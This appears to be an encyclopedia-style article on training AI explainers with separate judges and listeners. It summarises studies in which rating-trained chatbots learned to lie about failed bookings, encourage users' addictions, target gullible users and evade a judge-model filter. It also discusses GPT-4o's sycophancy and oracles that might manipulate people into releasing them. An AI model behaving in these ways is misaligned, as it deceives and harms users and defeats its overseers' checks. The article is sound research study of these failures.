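# Separating the judge of an explanation from its listener

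## The three roles: explainer, listener and judge

Separating the judge from the listener is a way of training artificial intelligence (AI) systems that explain things to people. Developers train many of these systems by having someone score their explanations, then making high-scoring explanations more common. In the simplest arrangement, the listener gives the score. She may feel convinced by a wrong explanation, and training on her score then reinforces whatever convinced her. When the roles are separated, the score comes from a different judge, such as an expert, a second AI model, or a rater who never learns how the explanation affected the listener.

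The *explainer* is the AI system that produces the explanation and is being trained. The *listener* is the person or model the explanation is for. The *judge* is whoever or whatever scores the explanation; a language model that does this is called a *judge model*. One person can be both listener and judge, as when an assistant explains a mortgage offer to a home buyer and then asks her to rate the explanation. If the developers instead show the conversation to a mortgage adviser and train on his score, he is the judge and she is only the listener.

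### Training on a score

A language model writes text one fragment at a time. At each step, it uses billions of adjustable numbers to assign a probability to every fragment that could come next. It picks fragments partly at random, so it can answer the same question in many ways. Reinforcement learning, which means training on a score, relies on this variety. In the ChatGPT training loop that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The score that these updates increase is called the *reward*.

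People are too slow to rate every response, so developers usually train a model to imitate their ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method. People compare responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from their choices to give any text a single score. Lambert calls this signal "at best a proxy objective". It stands in for what the developers want, and where the two differ, training optimises for the score. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. A reward model also reproduces the preferences of the people it imitates, so one trained on buyers' ratings gives high scores to whatever pleases buyers.

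Suppose the mortgage offer is a 30-year loan of $300,000, at 4 per cent for two years and 7 per cent after that. The monthly payment starts at about $1,432 and then rises to about $1,966. Refinancing (replacing the loan with a new one) in the first two years carries a penalty of 3 per cent of the balance, close to $9,000.

The assistant has two ways of explaining this. The confident explanation gives the payment as $1,432 and tells the buyer not to worry about the later rate, since she can refinance for free before it starts. That is false. The careful explanation gives both payments, states the penalty, and adds that nobody knows what a new loan will cost in two years. Here are some invented scores out of ten:

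| Explanation | Buyer's satisfaction | Mortgage adviser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | 9 | 2 |
| Careful and correct | 6 | 8 |

Suppose two training runs differ only in whether the scores come from the buyer or the adviser. In both, the assistant starts by giving each explanation half the time, and each round multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by 1.5 for every three points of difference. (Real algorithms are noisier but push in the same direction.) The buyer scores the wrong explanation three points higher, so five rounds multiply its odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the assistant then gives it 88 per cent of the time. The adviser scores the correct explanation six points higher, so each round multiplies its odds by 2.25, and after five rounds the assistant gives it 98 per cent of the time.

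### How far a listener's score can go wrong

The invented scores assume that the buyer misses the error and marks down the caution. Both assumptions have some support. *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), a study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found that the cost forms then in use failed to convey key costs to many borrowers. The FTC interviewed 36 recent mortgage customers and tested forms on 819. *How to Improve Mortgage Disclosures* (Salmon, 2007) reports that two thirds did not know that refinancing within two years would cost them a substantial penalty, which is the fact that the confident explanation gets wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the human preference data developers use for training is biased against text that expresses uncertainty.

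Feeling that one has understood is weak evidence too. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, showed 149 physics learners one of two videos on force, comparable in length and comprehensibility. One taught the correct concept and the other taught common misconceptions as if they were science. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) summarizes this research as finding that misconceptions presented as correct explanations can produce a strong but unwarranted sense of understanding. Researchers still ask people how well they feel they have understood. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding model-written explanations to charts about AI systems raised perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 participants, and either mortgage explanation could do the same.

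Listeners do catch some errors, though. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to assess 15 chatbot answers to medical questions. Accuracy was the strongest predictor of trust. Inaccurate advice scored about two points lower on a seven-point scale, and a confident tone made little difference. Still, between 11 per cent (on heartburn) and 36 per cent (on headache with visual disturbance) of people mistook each piece of inaccurate advice for accurate. The survey was exploratory, and the researchers labelled only five of its answers inaccurate. If the result holds more widely, listeners score accurate answers higher on average. But training on their scores still amplifies the wrong answers that score well, which are the ones listeners fail to catch.

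The closest real parallel to the mortgage assistant is a shopping adviser. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to advise customers who could not see the products' features. A larger model played the customer and scored the advisers. One adviser, trained on scores given at the end of the conversation, learned to claim that two products had the 8K resolution a customer required, when neither did. The researchers trained other advisers on scores the simulated customer gave after learning how the purchase had turned out, then tested both kinds on 200 people.

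Before they knew whether their purchase met the requirement, people rated the two advisers almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate scores and 3.69 to the other. Once they knew, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64 per cent for the adviser trained on immediate scores and 23 per cent for the other. Liang and colleagues also computed a true utility, with −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable item. It was −0.16 for the adviser trained on immediate scores and 0.43 for the other.

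A similar split between users and experts appeared in a commercial product in April 2025. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for an update of its GPT-4o model. Users in a small trial liked the new version, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, but began to withdraw it three days later because the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI attributes this behaviour to several changes in combination, of which the ratings were only one.

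### Influence and manipulation

Every good explanation influences its listener. The careful explanation convinces the buyer that her payment will rise by more than $500 a month, which may lead her to turn the offer down. A training method that removed all influence on listeners would also remove explanation.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats any influence directed at changing belief or behaviour as persuasion. Within this, it distinguishes rational persuasion, which appeals to reasoning and evidence, from manipulation, which deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The word "deliberately" fits a trained model badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps those that increase some behaviour. The algorithm could end up with methods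 that we would call manipulative in a human being, without any intention behind them. Of the accounts of manipulation in that entry, Michael Klenk's fits this case best. He holds that a manipulator disregards whether the method of influence reveals reasons to the person being influenced.

As a working definition, *manipulation* is changing what someone believes or approves by means that do not depend on the claim being true or the advice being good. If the lender dropped the penalty from the contract, the careful explanation would have to change, but the confident one would not, because its reassurance never depended on the contract. An explanation made only of true sentences can also fail this test if it would leave out the penalty whether or not there was one. Tone is harder to classify, because a warm manner that keeps the buyer listening to the right figures does little harm, but the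 same manner could make her accept the wrong ones.

### Three routes to a higher score

Tracing the causes of a system's reward can show where the system might gain from manipulating people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) does this with a diagram whose arrows run from the system's action to whatever it affects, and on to the reward. If a path runs through a person's beliefs or behaviour, the system has an incentive to change them. It may never act on that incentive, for example because its training was too short. Three such paths can raise an explanation's score without making the explanation any better.

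In the *listener route*, an explanation raises its score by changing the listener. When the buyer is the judge, for example, the explanation changes her and the rating she gives goes up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) finds that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to raise ratings in this way.

In the *judge route*, a separate judge reads the explanation and scores it. The mortgage adviser, acting as judge, reads the conversation and finds a reference to a clause that permits free refinancing. The contract has no such clause, but he is busy and does not open it. The buyer's opinion plays no part in the score. Liang and colleagues make the general point that a separate evaluator's beliefs, like a user's, depend on what the AI wrote, so the AI can influence both.

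In the *relay route*, the explanation affects the listener, whose response then affects the score a separate judge gives. Here the adviser also sees the buyer's delighted comment and takes it as a sign that the explanation worked. He can do this without believing anything false about mortgages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which a man fakes suicidal intent to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who requests his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to grant the officer's request. An adviser who has been instructed to count customer satisfaction is in the psychiatrist's position.

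How much this matters depends on the weight the adviser gives to the buyer's reaction. If that weight is *w*, between 0 and 1, his own opinion has weight 1 − *w*. With the scores above, the confident explanation gets 2(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, or 2 + 7*w*, and the careful one gets 8(1 − *w*) + 6*w*, or 8 − 2*w*. The confident explanation, which is wrong, beats the careful one only when *w* exceeds two thirds. A smaller distortion can win at a lower weight. A softened explanation that mentions the penalty only in passing might score 8 with the buyer and 7 with the adviser. Its total would be 7 + *w*, which exceeds the careful one's once *w* passes one third.

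Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, explicitly combined listeners' and experts' scores to train a chatbot at Meta. Two reward models were based on annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a third predicted whether a user would leave a heart reaction. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the rate of heart reactions in live use rose by 9.7 per cent. With a weight of 0.3, it rose by 28 per cent, but the helpfulness score fell further than with 0.1. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. When trained too strongly for hearts, the model began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

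### What each kind of separation closes

Separation *by person* means that someone other than the listener gives the score. This closes the listener route but creates the judge route, which did not exist while the buyer did her own scoring. It also leaves the relay route open if the judge sees the listener's reaction. Han and colleagues object that expert annotators may not share the priorities of ordinary users. A related danger with the mortgage forms is that an adviser who knows the subject can approve an explanation the buyer cannot follow. The FTC study avoided this by checking whether borrowers could identify the costs, rather than asking an expert or asking the borrowers whether they were happy.

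In separation *by occasion*, the judge scores something other than what the listener received. The assistant drafts two explanations independently; the buyer hears one and the judge scores the other. Decoupled approval develops this idea fully by training on a score for an action sampled independently of the action carried out. Changing the buyer does not raise the assistant's score, so the listener route and the relay route both close. They close fully only if what the buyer hears does not affect how the judge scores the other draft. The judge route stays open, because the draft the judge reads can still mislead him.

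Separation *by information* means that the judge sees the explanation but none of its effects, such as the buyer's rating, her comments or whether she signed. This closes the relay route. It presupposes separation by person, since the buyer will always know some of the explanation's effects on her. The drawback is that the judge must score the explanation before any outcome is known, and has to predict for himself that the buyer will try to refinance and run into the penalty. Liang and colleagues instead gave their judge hindsight, using outcomes from a simulation that could run without access to the conversation, so the adviser had no means of distorting them.

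Under all three separations, the explainer could still manipulate the judge, because the judge has to read something the explainer wrote. A model trained this way may learn to manipulate the judge instead of the listener. That could be an improvement if the judge is harder to fool, as an expert may be compared with a buyer. Developers can also check for the problem with a held-out judge, whose scores are never used as reward. But if the adviser approves the explanation with the invented clause, training makes that explanation more common, and later buyers will hear it too.

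## A chatbot rewarded by its users' ratings, with a judge model added as a check

When developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings, the listener is also the judge, so the chatbot can earn reward by influencing the listener. Williams and Carroll trained a chatbot this way with simulated users to see what the ratings would reinforce. They then added a language model as a second judge. It could remove conversations from the training data, but the users' ratings remained the reward.

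### Four tasks and a simulated user

The experiment had four tasks. In the therapy task, a user describes a problem such as drinking or gambling and hopes to hear that it is fine to carry on. In the advice task, the user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the politics task, the user asks a question that reveals his opinion. In the booking task, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that none was used twice.

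A language model also played the user and rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers decided what these users would like. The therapy user gave high ratings for encouragement, and the booking user tended to give low ratings when told of an error. In the advice task, a user who went ahead with the harmful act enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and Carroll concede that this last set-up is unrealistic.

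The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round of training, it held 160 conversations. The researchers marked the ten with the highest ratings as good and the ten with the lowest as bad, to imitate real users, who tend to press thumbs-up or thumbs-down only when especially pleased or annoyed. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad, without needing side-by-side comparisons. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

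Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The therapy chatbot told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy tickets would be a kind of temporary loan. In the politics task, the chatbot came to agree strongly with whatever the user believed. In the advice task, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful act, and many more users went ahead with it. The booking chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded. At other times it acted as if it had never tried to book, or suggested the trip was a bad idea, for example because of the weather in New York.

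The researchers wrote the users' preferences, so these results don't measure how many real people reward harmful answers. They do show how easily a chatbot learns to satisfy such preferences during training. Nobody gave the chatbot examples of lying or of praising drug use. It produced slightly worse answers by chance, and the ratings reinforced them. The same thing happened with three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

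### When only a few users can be manipulated

Williams and Carroll ran the therapy task with a mixed population of users, because most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction. Some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval, while the others rewarded good advice. The model read notes about each user, which described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

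Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds, the only clue was the user's favourite colour (red for gameable users, blue for the rest) instead of the word "gullible", and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. The researchers suspect that describing someone as gullible had made it more careful. When nothing in the opening message separated the two groups, the chatbot could tell them apart only as the conversation went on, and it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

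This makes the damage hard to detect from average test scores. On standard tests of toxicity and of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the trained chatbots often scored about the same as before. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users showed no difference at all.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the tasks with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. One model predicted the users' satisfaction, and that prediction served as the reward. A separate held-out judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the harm. Its rankings of 150 responses by harm agreed with the three researchers' rankings about as well as those agreed with one another, though it rated the therapy and advice responses less harmful than the researchers did.

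The effect of model size depended on the task. In the therapy task, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation (−1 would mean that exploitation always fell as size rose). In the advice and politics tasks, larger models exploited these users more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice task more like the therapy task step by step. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. The pattern came close to that of the therapy task only after they also described the vulnerable users openly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning and to be better at noticing from a user's tone that he wants approval.

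The researchers also could not tell in advance which models would go wrong. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no sign of exploitation in the therapy task for the first half of training. Its level of exploitation then rose sharply and exceeded that of the smallest models.

### The judge model as a filter

Williams and Carroll tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up 75 per cent of the data, this did little to stop the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

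The second remedy was the judge model. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and vetoed the harmful ones, however much the user had liked them. The researchers tried it in four versions:

- a general instruction to say whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful;
- the same question with a written set of principles, or "constitution", to apply;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2;
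- the general instruction again, but with vetoed conversations added to the bad examples instead of thrown away.

The filter often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. Combining the finer harm score with the use of vetoed conversations as bad examples did not produce the sum of their separate benefits. The problems differed from task to task.

In the therapy and politics tasks, the conversations that the judge model let through were much less harmful than the chatbot's average. Yet the chatbot could still learn to produce harmful answers consistently after training only on borderline cases that the judge considered acceptable. A likely explanation is that borderline and extreme answers share features, such as praising the user's plan and not mentioning its drawbacks, so reinforcing borderline answers also makes extreme ones more common. Discarding the extreme answers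 does not discourage them. The fourth version tried to discourage them directly but did not do noticeably better than the others, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete.

In the booking and advice tasks, the judge missed much of the harm. The filter stopped the booking chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which pleased them more than news of an error and got past the judge. Williams and Carroll consider this harder to detect than the lie, which a user would discover on arriving without a ticket. They had expected the filter to work here because the judge could see that the booking had failed. They had also told the judge that the user could not see this, and that hiding an error was an example of deception.

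The judge's failure is even stranger because GPT-4o-mini also did most of the grading for the researchers' own charts. When asked whether the chatbot was nudging the user not to book, it found the behaviour often enough for the researchers to plot its rise, but it let many similar conversations through when asked whether the chatbot was doing harm. The question may matter as much as the choice of judge, and a developer has to think of nudging before asking a judge to look for it.

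### Why a filter is different from a new judge

All four versions kept the user's rating in the reward. The judge model filtered the conversations the chatbot could learn from, but the user's rating still determined which of the remaining ones were reinforced. The chatbot could therefore still be rewarded for manipulating users if the manipulation was mild enough to pass the judge.

In the mortgage example, the buyer and the adviser gave 9 and 2 to the confident explanation, 6 and 8 to the careful one, and 8 and 7 to the softened one. If the adviser vetoes anything he would score below 5, the confident explanation is excluded, and the buyer's scores favour the softened one over the careful one by two points. If those two start out equally common and the odds shift at the same rate as before, the assistant gives the softened explanation 79 per cent of the time after five rounds. If the adviser's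 score replaces the buyer's, that share is 34 per cent instead.

One advantage of the filter over the replacement is that an explanation that has passed gains nothing by impressing the adviser further. Under the replacement, every extra point from him counts, including points won by misleading him. The filter therefore puts less pressure on the judge, but it leaves the pressure on the listener in place. A strict enough filter would also remove the softened explanation, but it would discard more of the training data, and the judge models were already vetoing a large share of conversations in most tasks.

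Williams and Carroll give a reason to expect outside judges to be harder to manipulate than users. The chatbot can learn a user's weaknesses from his profile or messages, but it usually knows nothing about the person who will grade it, so it can use only tricks that work on graders in general. However, they also cite an experiment in which training on outside graders' scores taught models to mislead those graders. The argument is weaker for a judge model. If the same model with the same instructions reads every conversation, there is only one grader, and the chatbot can learn that grader's blind spots through repeated training without being given a description of it, as the booking chatbot did with one blind spot.

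### User ratings in deployed chatbots

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 mixed judges by combining users' ratings with other reward signals, which covered matters such as correctness and safety. OpenAI considers user ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In the mortgage example, this is like giving the buyer's reaction more weight relative to the adviser's opinion.

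OpenAI also had separate judges who took no part in the training, and they did not stop the launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. The expert testers were not explicitly told to look for it either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Those with doubts had only their impressions to set against favourable numbers. They may have noticed a problem because their opinions were not part of the reward, so training had not taught the model to please them.

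Afterwards OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, which in effect gives its testers a veto over the whole model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The listener would still be the judge under that change, but would judge later.

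Meta's developers had tried a filter at an earlier stage, on the data used to train their reward model to predict heart reactions. Users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even when the refusal is right, so the reward model gave low scores to proper refusals. Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to remove such examples, saw only marginal improvement, and relied on a separate safety reward instead. A safety filter would not have caught the chatbot's habit of saying goodbye, because a farewell is not unsafe. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent in the version trained hardest for hearts.

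*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving conversational models in live use, reports a similar bias in thumbs-up ratings. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and tend not to give one when the chatbot asks a clarifying question. A model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore scores a long answer above a useful question. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using these predictions directly as reward but kept them as additional scores for ranking candidate answers, so users' ratings still have some influence on training.

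A newer approach does without ratings and learns from what users write next. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot told to answer yes or no, which replies with a full sentence and gets a complaint. The method shows the model the complaint and measures how likely it would now be to write each fragment of its original answer. The training signal for a fragment is

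log π(fragment | question, complaint) − log π(fragment | question),

where π is the probability the model assigns, given also the answer so far. Fragments that look worse in the light of the complaint get a negative value. This uses the listener's knowledge of what went wrong, which a thumbs-down does not convey. It can only correct faults that the listener notices, however. A user who believes that his flight is booked will reply with thanks, and nothing in his message points to the error.

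### Where Claude's users and a separate judge disagree

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and compared users' ratings with a separate judge's opinion. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": the conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, the user might leave moral judgements to the chatbot, or the user might leave personal decisions and actions to it. They call it potential because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to think or do.

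The judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. Usually the chatbot had agreed too readily with what the user already believed, for instance that relatives or government agencies were persecuting him, rather than inventing anything.

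The researchers compared ratings across more than 500,000 conversations from a year of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Conversations with moderate or severe potential, of all three kinds, received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. So did those in which the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when the user showed signs of having acted against his own values or adopted a moral judgement that was not really his. This resembles the shopping experiment, in which ratings fell sharply once customers learned what they had bought. But the low ratings in these conversations are partly a result of the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs the judge looked for.

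These ratings do not prove that training on them would make Claude more disempowering. They cover whole conversations, come only from people who chose to rate, and don't show how the same people would have rated a better answer. A user who wants to hear that he is right may also be easy to please in other ways. Still, the association among these real users is in the direction one would expect from the simulated therapy users.

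Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a more general judge would discourage disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers. From increasingly large groups of these answers, the researchers selected the one scored highest by a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of disempowering selections would have risen with group size if the reward model favoured disempowerment and fallen if it penalised it, but the share did not change substantially. The grading was noisy and the prompts were artificial, but these results suggest that replacing users' ratings with a general-purpose judge would remove one source of pressure towards disempowering answers while adding little pressure against them.

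## Two proposals by Stuart Armstrong: answers nobody reads and exams set by a second AI

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described two ways of rewarding an AI without asking anyone's opinion of its answers. One compares the AI's prediction with what later happened, in cases where nobody had read the prediction. The other tests whether a listener can answer questions about what the AI taught her.

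### Scoring a prediction that nobody has read

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. It can still cause harm, because people act on its answers. If investors trust the oracle and it predicts that a company will fail, they may sell their shares and cause the failure. Rewarding the oracle for accuracy therefore rewards self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume, as a worst case, that a very capable oracle has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward.

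Their *counterfactual oracle* works like this:

1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. Usually, the developers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* happens instead. No human ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer against it.

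The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)², which expands to −o² + 2oF − F². The oracle cannot affect the last term, and Armstrong had already used the rest as a score in *True answers from AI*. Let p be the probability of an erasure and m the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. Apart from a constant, the expected reward is p(−o² + 2om). Its slope, p(−2o + 2m), is zero when o = m, so the honest estimate earns the most.

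The derivation works because m does not depend on o. After an erasure, nobody reads the answer, so it cannot influence anyone. If someone does read it, the reward is zero whatever she does. This closes both the listener route and the relay route. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing in a diagram of two worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The answer can change the first world, but nothing in that world affects the reward.

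Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, publishing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published predictions did not, because publication kept changing the profits.

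Training on published predictions could have removed that error, but only by inflating the predictions. For the same company, a prediction of 10.5 would have been correct, since 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5, but it would also have raised the company's profit by 75 per cent. This example has only one self-fulfilling answer per company. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that there are usually several, and that choosing among them is itself an action.

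### Which questions the oracle can handle

The question must have an outcome that an automated system can measure even when nobody has read the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. Armstrong gave a more elaborate example when he announced a *Contest* for good questions in 2019. A funder choosing among a million research projects can commit to funding two at random whenever an erasure happens and comparing them after a year. The oracle can then predict which project would most consistently outperform another chosen at random.

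The oracle is well suited to warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acted on them, and a counterfactual oracle reports what will happen if nobody hears the warning. For other questions this is a drawback. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* objects that the oracle's answer assumes nobody learns it, so once somebody reads it, it may no longer describe the actual world. Armstrong acknowledged this problem in the contest announcement. How much it matters depends on the question. A forecast of interest rates is just as accurate after one home buyer has read it, but perhaps not after every bank has.

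Explanations are a harder case, because they can't inform anyone if nobody reads them. The best contest entries suggest a solution. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, they asked what people would have produced if they had done the work themselves. Wei Dai, who won the prize for counterfactual oracles, proposed predicting the most popular posts on a research forum. After an erasure, people would write their posts as usual, and a model would measure how closely the prediction resembled them.

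A mortgage assistant could similarly predict the letter an adviser would write to a buyer. When the assistant's letter is erased, the adviser would write his own without having seen it, so the assistant could gain nothing by misleading him. But its letter would be no clearer than his, and the target would include any bad habits he has. Wei Dai also warned that the predicted text might exploit flaws in the model that measures similarity, in which case the judge route would run through that model.

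### What the oracle's safety depends on

Armstrong and O'Rourke state that their argument holds only if the automated grader cannot be manipulated. A commenter on *Problems with counterfactual oracles* objected that this only moves the problem to the grader. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) argues that a grader can be simple enough to be secure if it only measures the distance between two numbers. Alex Turner replied that even this calculation runs on a physical machine, which a capable system might corrupt. The calculation is still much harder to exploit than a human reader or a language model.

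The design also assumes that the oracle pursues only its reward for the current question. Otherwise it could use a published answer to make later questions easier. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong replied that the designers choose the reward and can confine it to one question. Wei Dai added that training may still produce a model that pursues something other than the reward it was trained on.

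Other oracles can also undo the protection. If a user asks a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, the first oracle's best answer depends on what the second one tells her. The same could happen among investment firms with separate oracles. Unless the firms all erase answers on the same occasions, each oracle will learn from prices moved by the others' published answers.

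Rare erasures make learning slow. At a rate of one in a thousand, a thousand questions yield one useful lesson on average. But Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explains an advantage of random selection in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The answers to be scored are chosen after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict which ones will be chosen, the scored cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the scored cases should behave well on all of them.

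Later designs keep the idea without actually erasing answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking an AI to estimate an event's probability on the assumption that its answer will be deleted. A second copy then assesses whether showing people the answer would do harm, but doesn't change the answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) rules out selecting a predictor by the effects its predictions have after deployment, so saved versions can't be chosen by their later accuracy. Decoupled approval is also a related design.

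### An exam for the listener

A number reported honestly may still be useless to the person who receives it. Armstrong's *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017) describes an AI that truthfully reports that a plan will reduce cancer, but omits that this is because everyone will be dead. Other true statements are too technical for anyone to follow. Armstrong therefore proposed rewarding the explainer when its listener can correctly answer a question about the subject.

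He added a second AI, here called the translator, because the questions may be technical as well. The procedure is:

1. The explainer and the translator start with the same beliefs, P. The designers assemble a very large set of yes-or-no questions, defined formally enough for an AI to work out the answers.
2. The explainer receives new evidence and updates its beliefs to P′.
3. The explainer talks to the listener and tries to convey P′. It does not know which question might come up.
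4. With a small probability, ε, an exam follows. A random draw picks one question, and the translator puts it into words the listener is likely to understand.
5. The listener answers yes or no. Both AIs earn reward if she is right.

The translator never sees the new evidence, because if it knew the answer it could tell the listener. Its only contact with her is to give her the reworded question. If it could interview her, it could extract what the explainer had said, work out the answer and pass it back. In *Humans as a truth channel*, an earlier version of the proposal, Armstrong worries that she would then only be passing information between two machines and would not need to understand any of it.

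In the mortgage example, the exam might ask whether the buyer would owe a penalty of more than $5,000 if she refinanced after 18 months. The correct answer is yes. She would probably say so after the careful explanation, but after the confident one she would say no, and the explainer would earn nothing even though she enjoyed that explanation more.

With the exam, the explainer still earns reward by changing the listener, but now by changing her answers rather than her satisfaction. The exam also doesn't check whether the explainer's statements are true. If the buyer usually takes warnings too lightly, exaggerating the penalty could be the surest way to get her to correctly answer yes. Armstrong asks whether an AI should give people inaccurate information if, because of their biases, they end up with a more accurate picture.

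### Why the questions are balanced and the exam is a surprise

The designers choose yes-or-no questions for which the starting beliefs P give each answer a probability close to 50 per cent. If the right answer were "no" 99 per cent of the time, the explainer could tell the listener to always say no. A translator that knew the likely answer could also hint at it in its wording, but when the odds are nearly even, neither answer is likely enough for a hint to be useful.

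Even if every question starts at even odds, the new evidence may push most of the answers the same way. If it makes "yes" correct for 80 per cent of the questions, a listener who always says yes will score 80 per cent. Armstrong therefore includes the negation of every question, so that exactly half of the answers are "yes" whatever the evidence, and always saying yes scores 50 per cent.

A large set of questions protects against memorised answers, and drawing only one at random makes the exam short enough for a person to sit. If there are N questions and the listener has memorised the answers to k of them, guessing the rest, her chance of being right is

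k/N + ½(1 − k/N) = ½ + k/(2N).

A listener who has memorised the answers to a thousand of a million yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest would score 50.05 per cent on average. Teaching the listener something that applies to many questions would raise the score far more.

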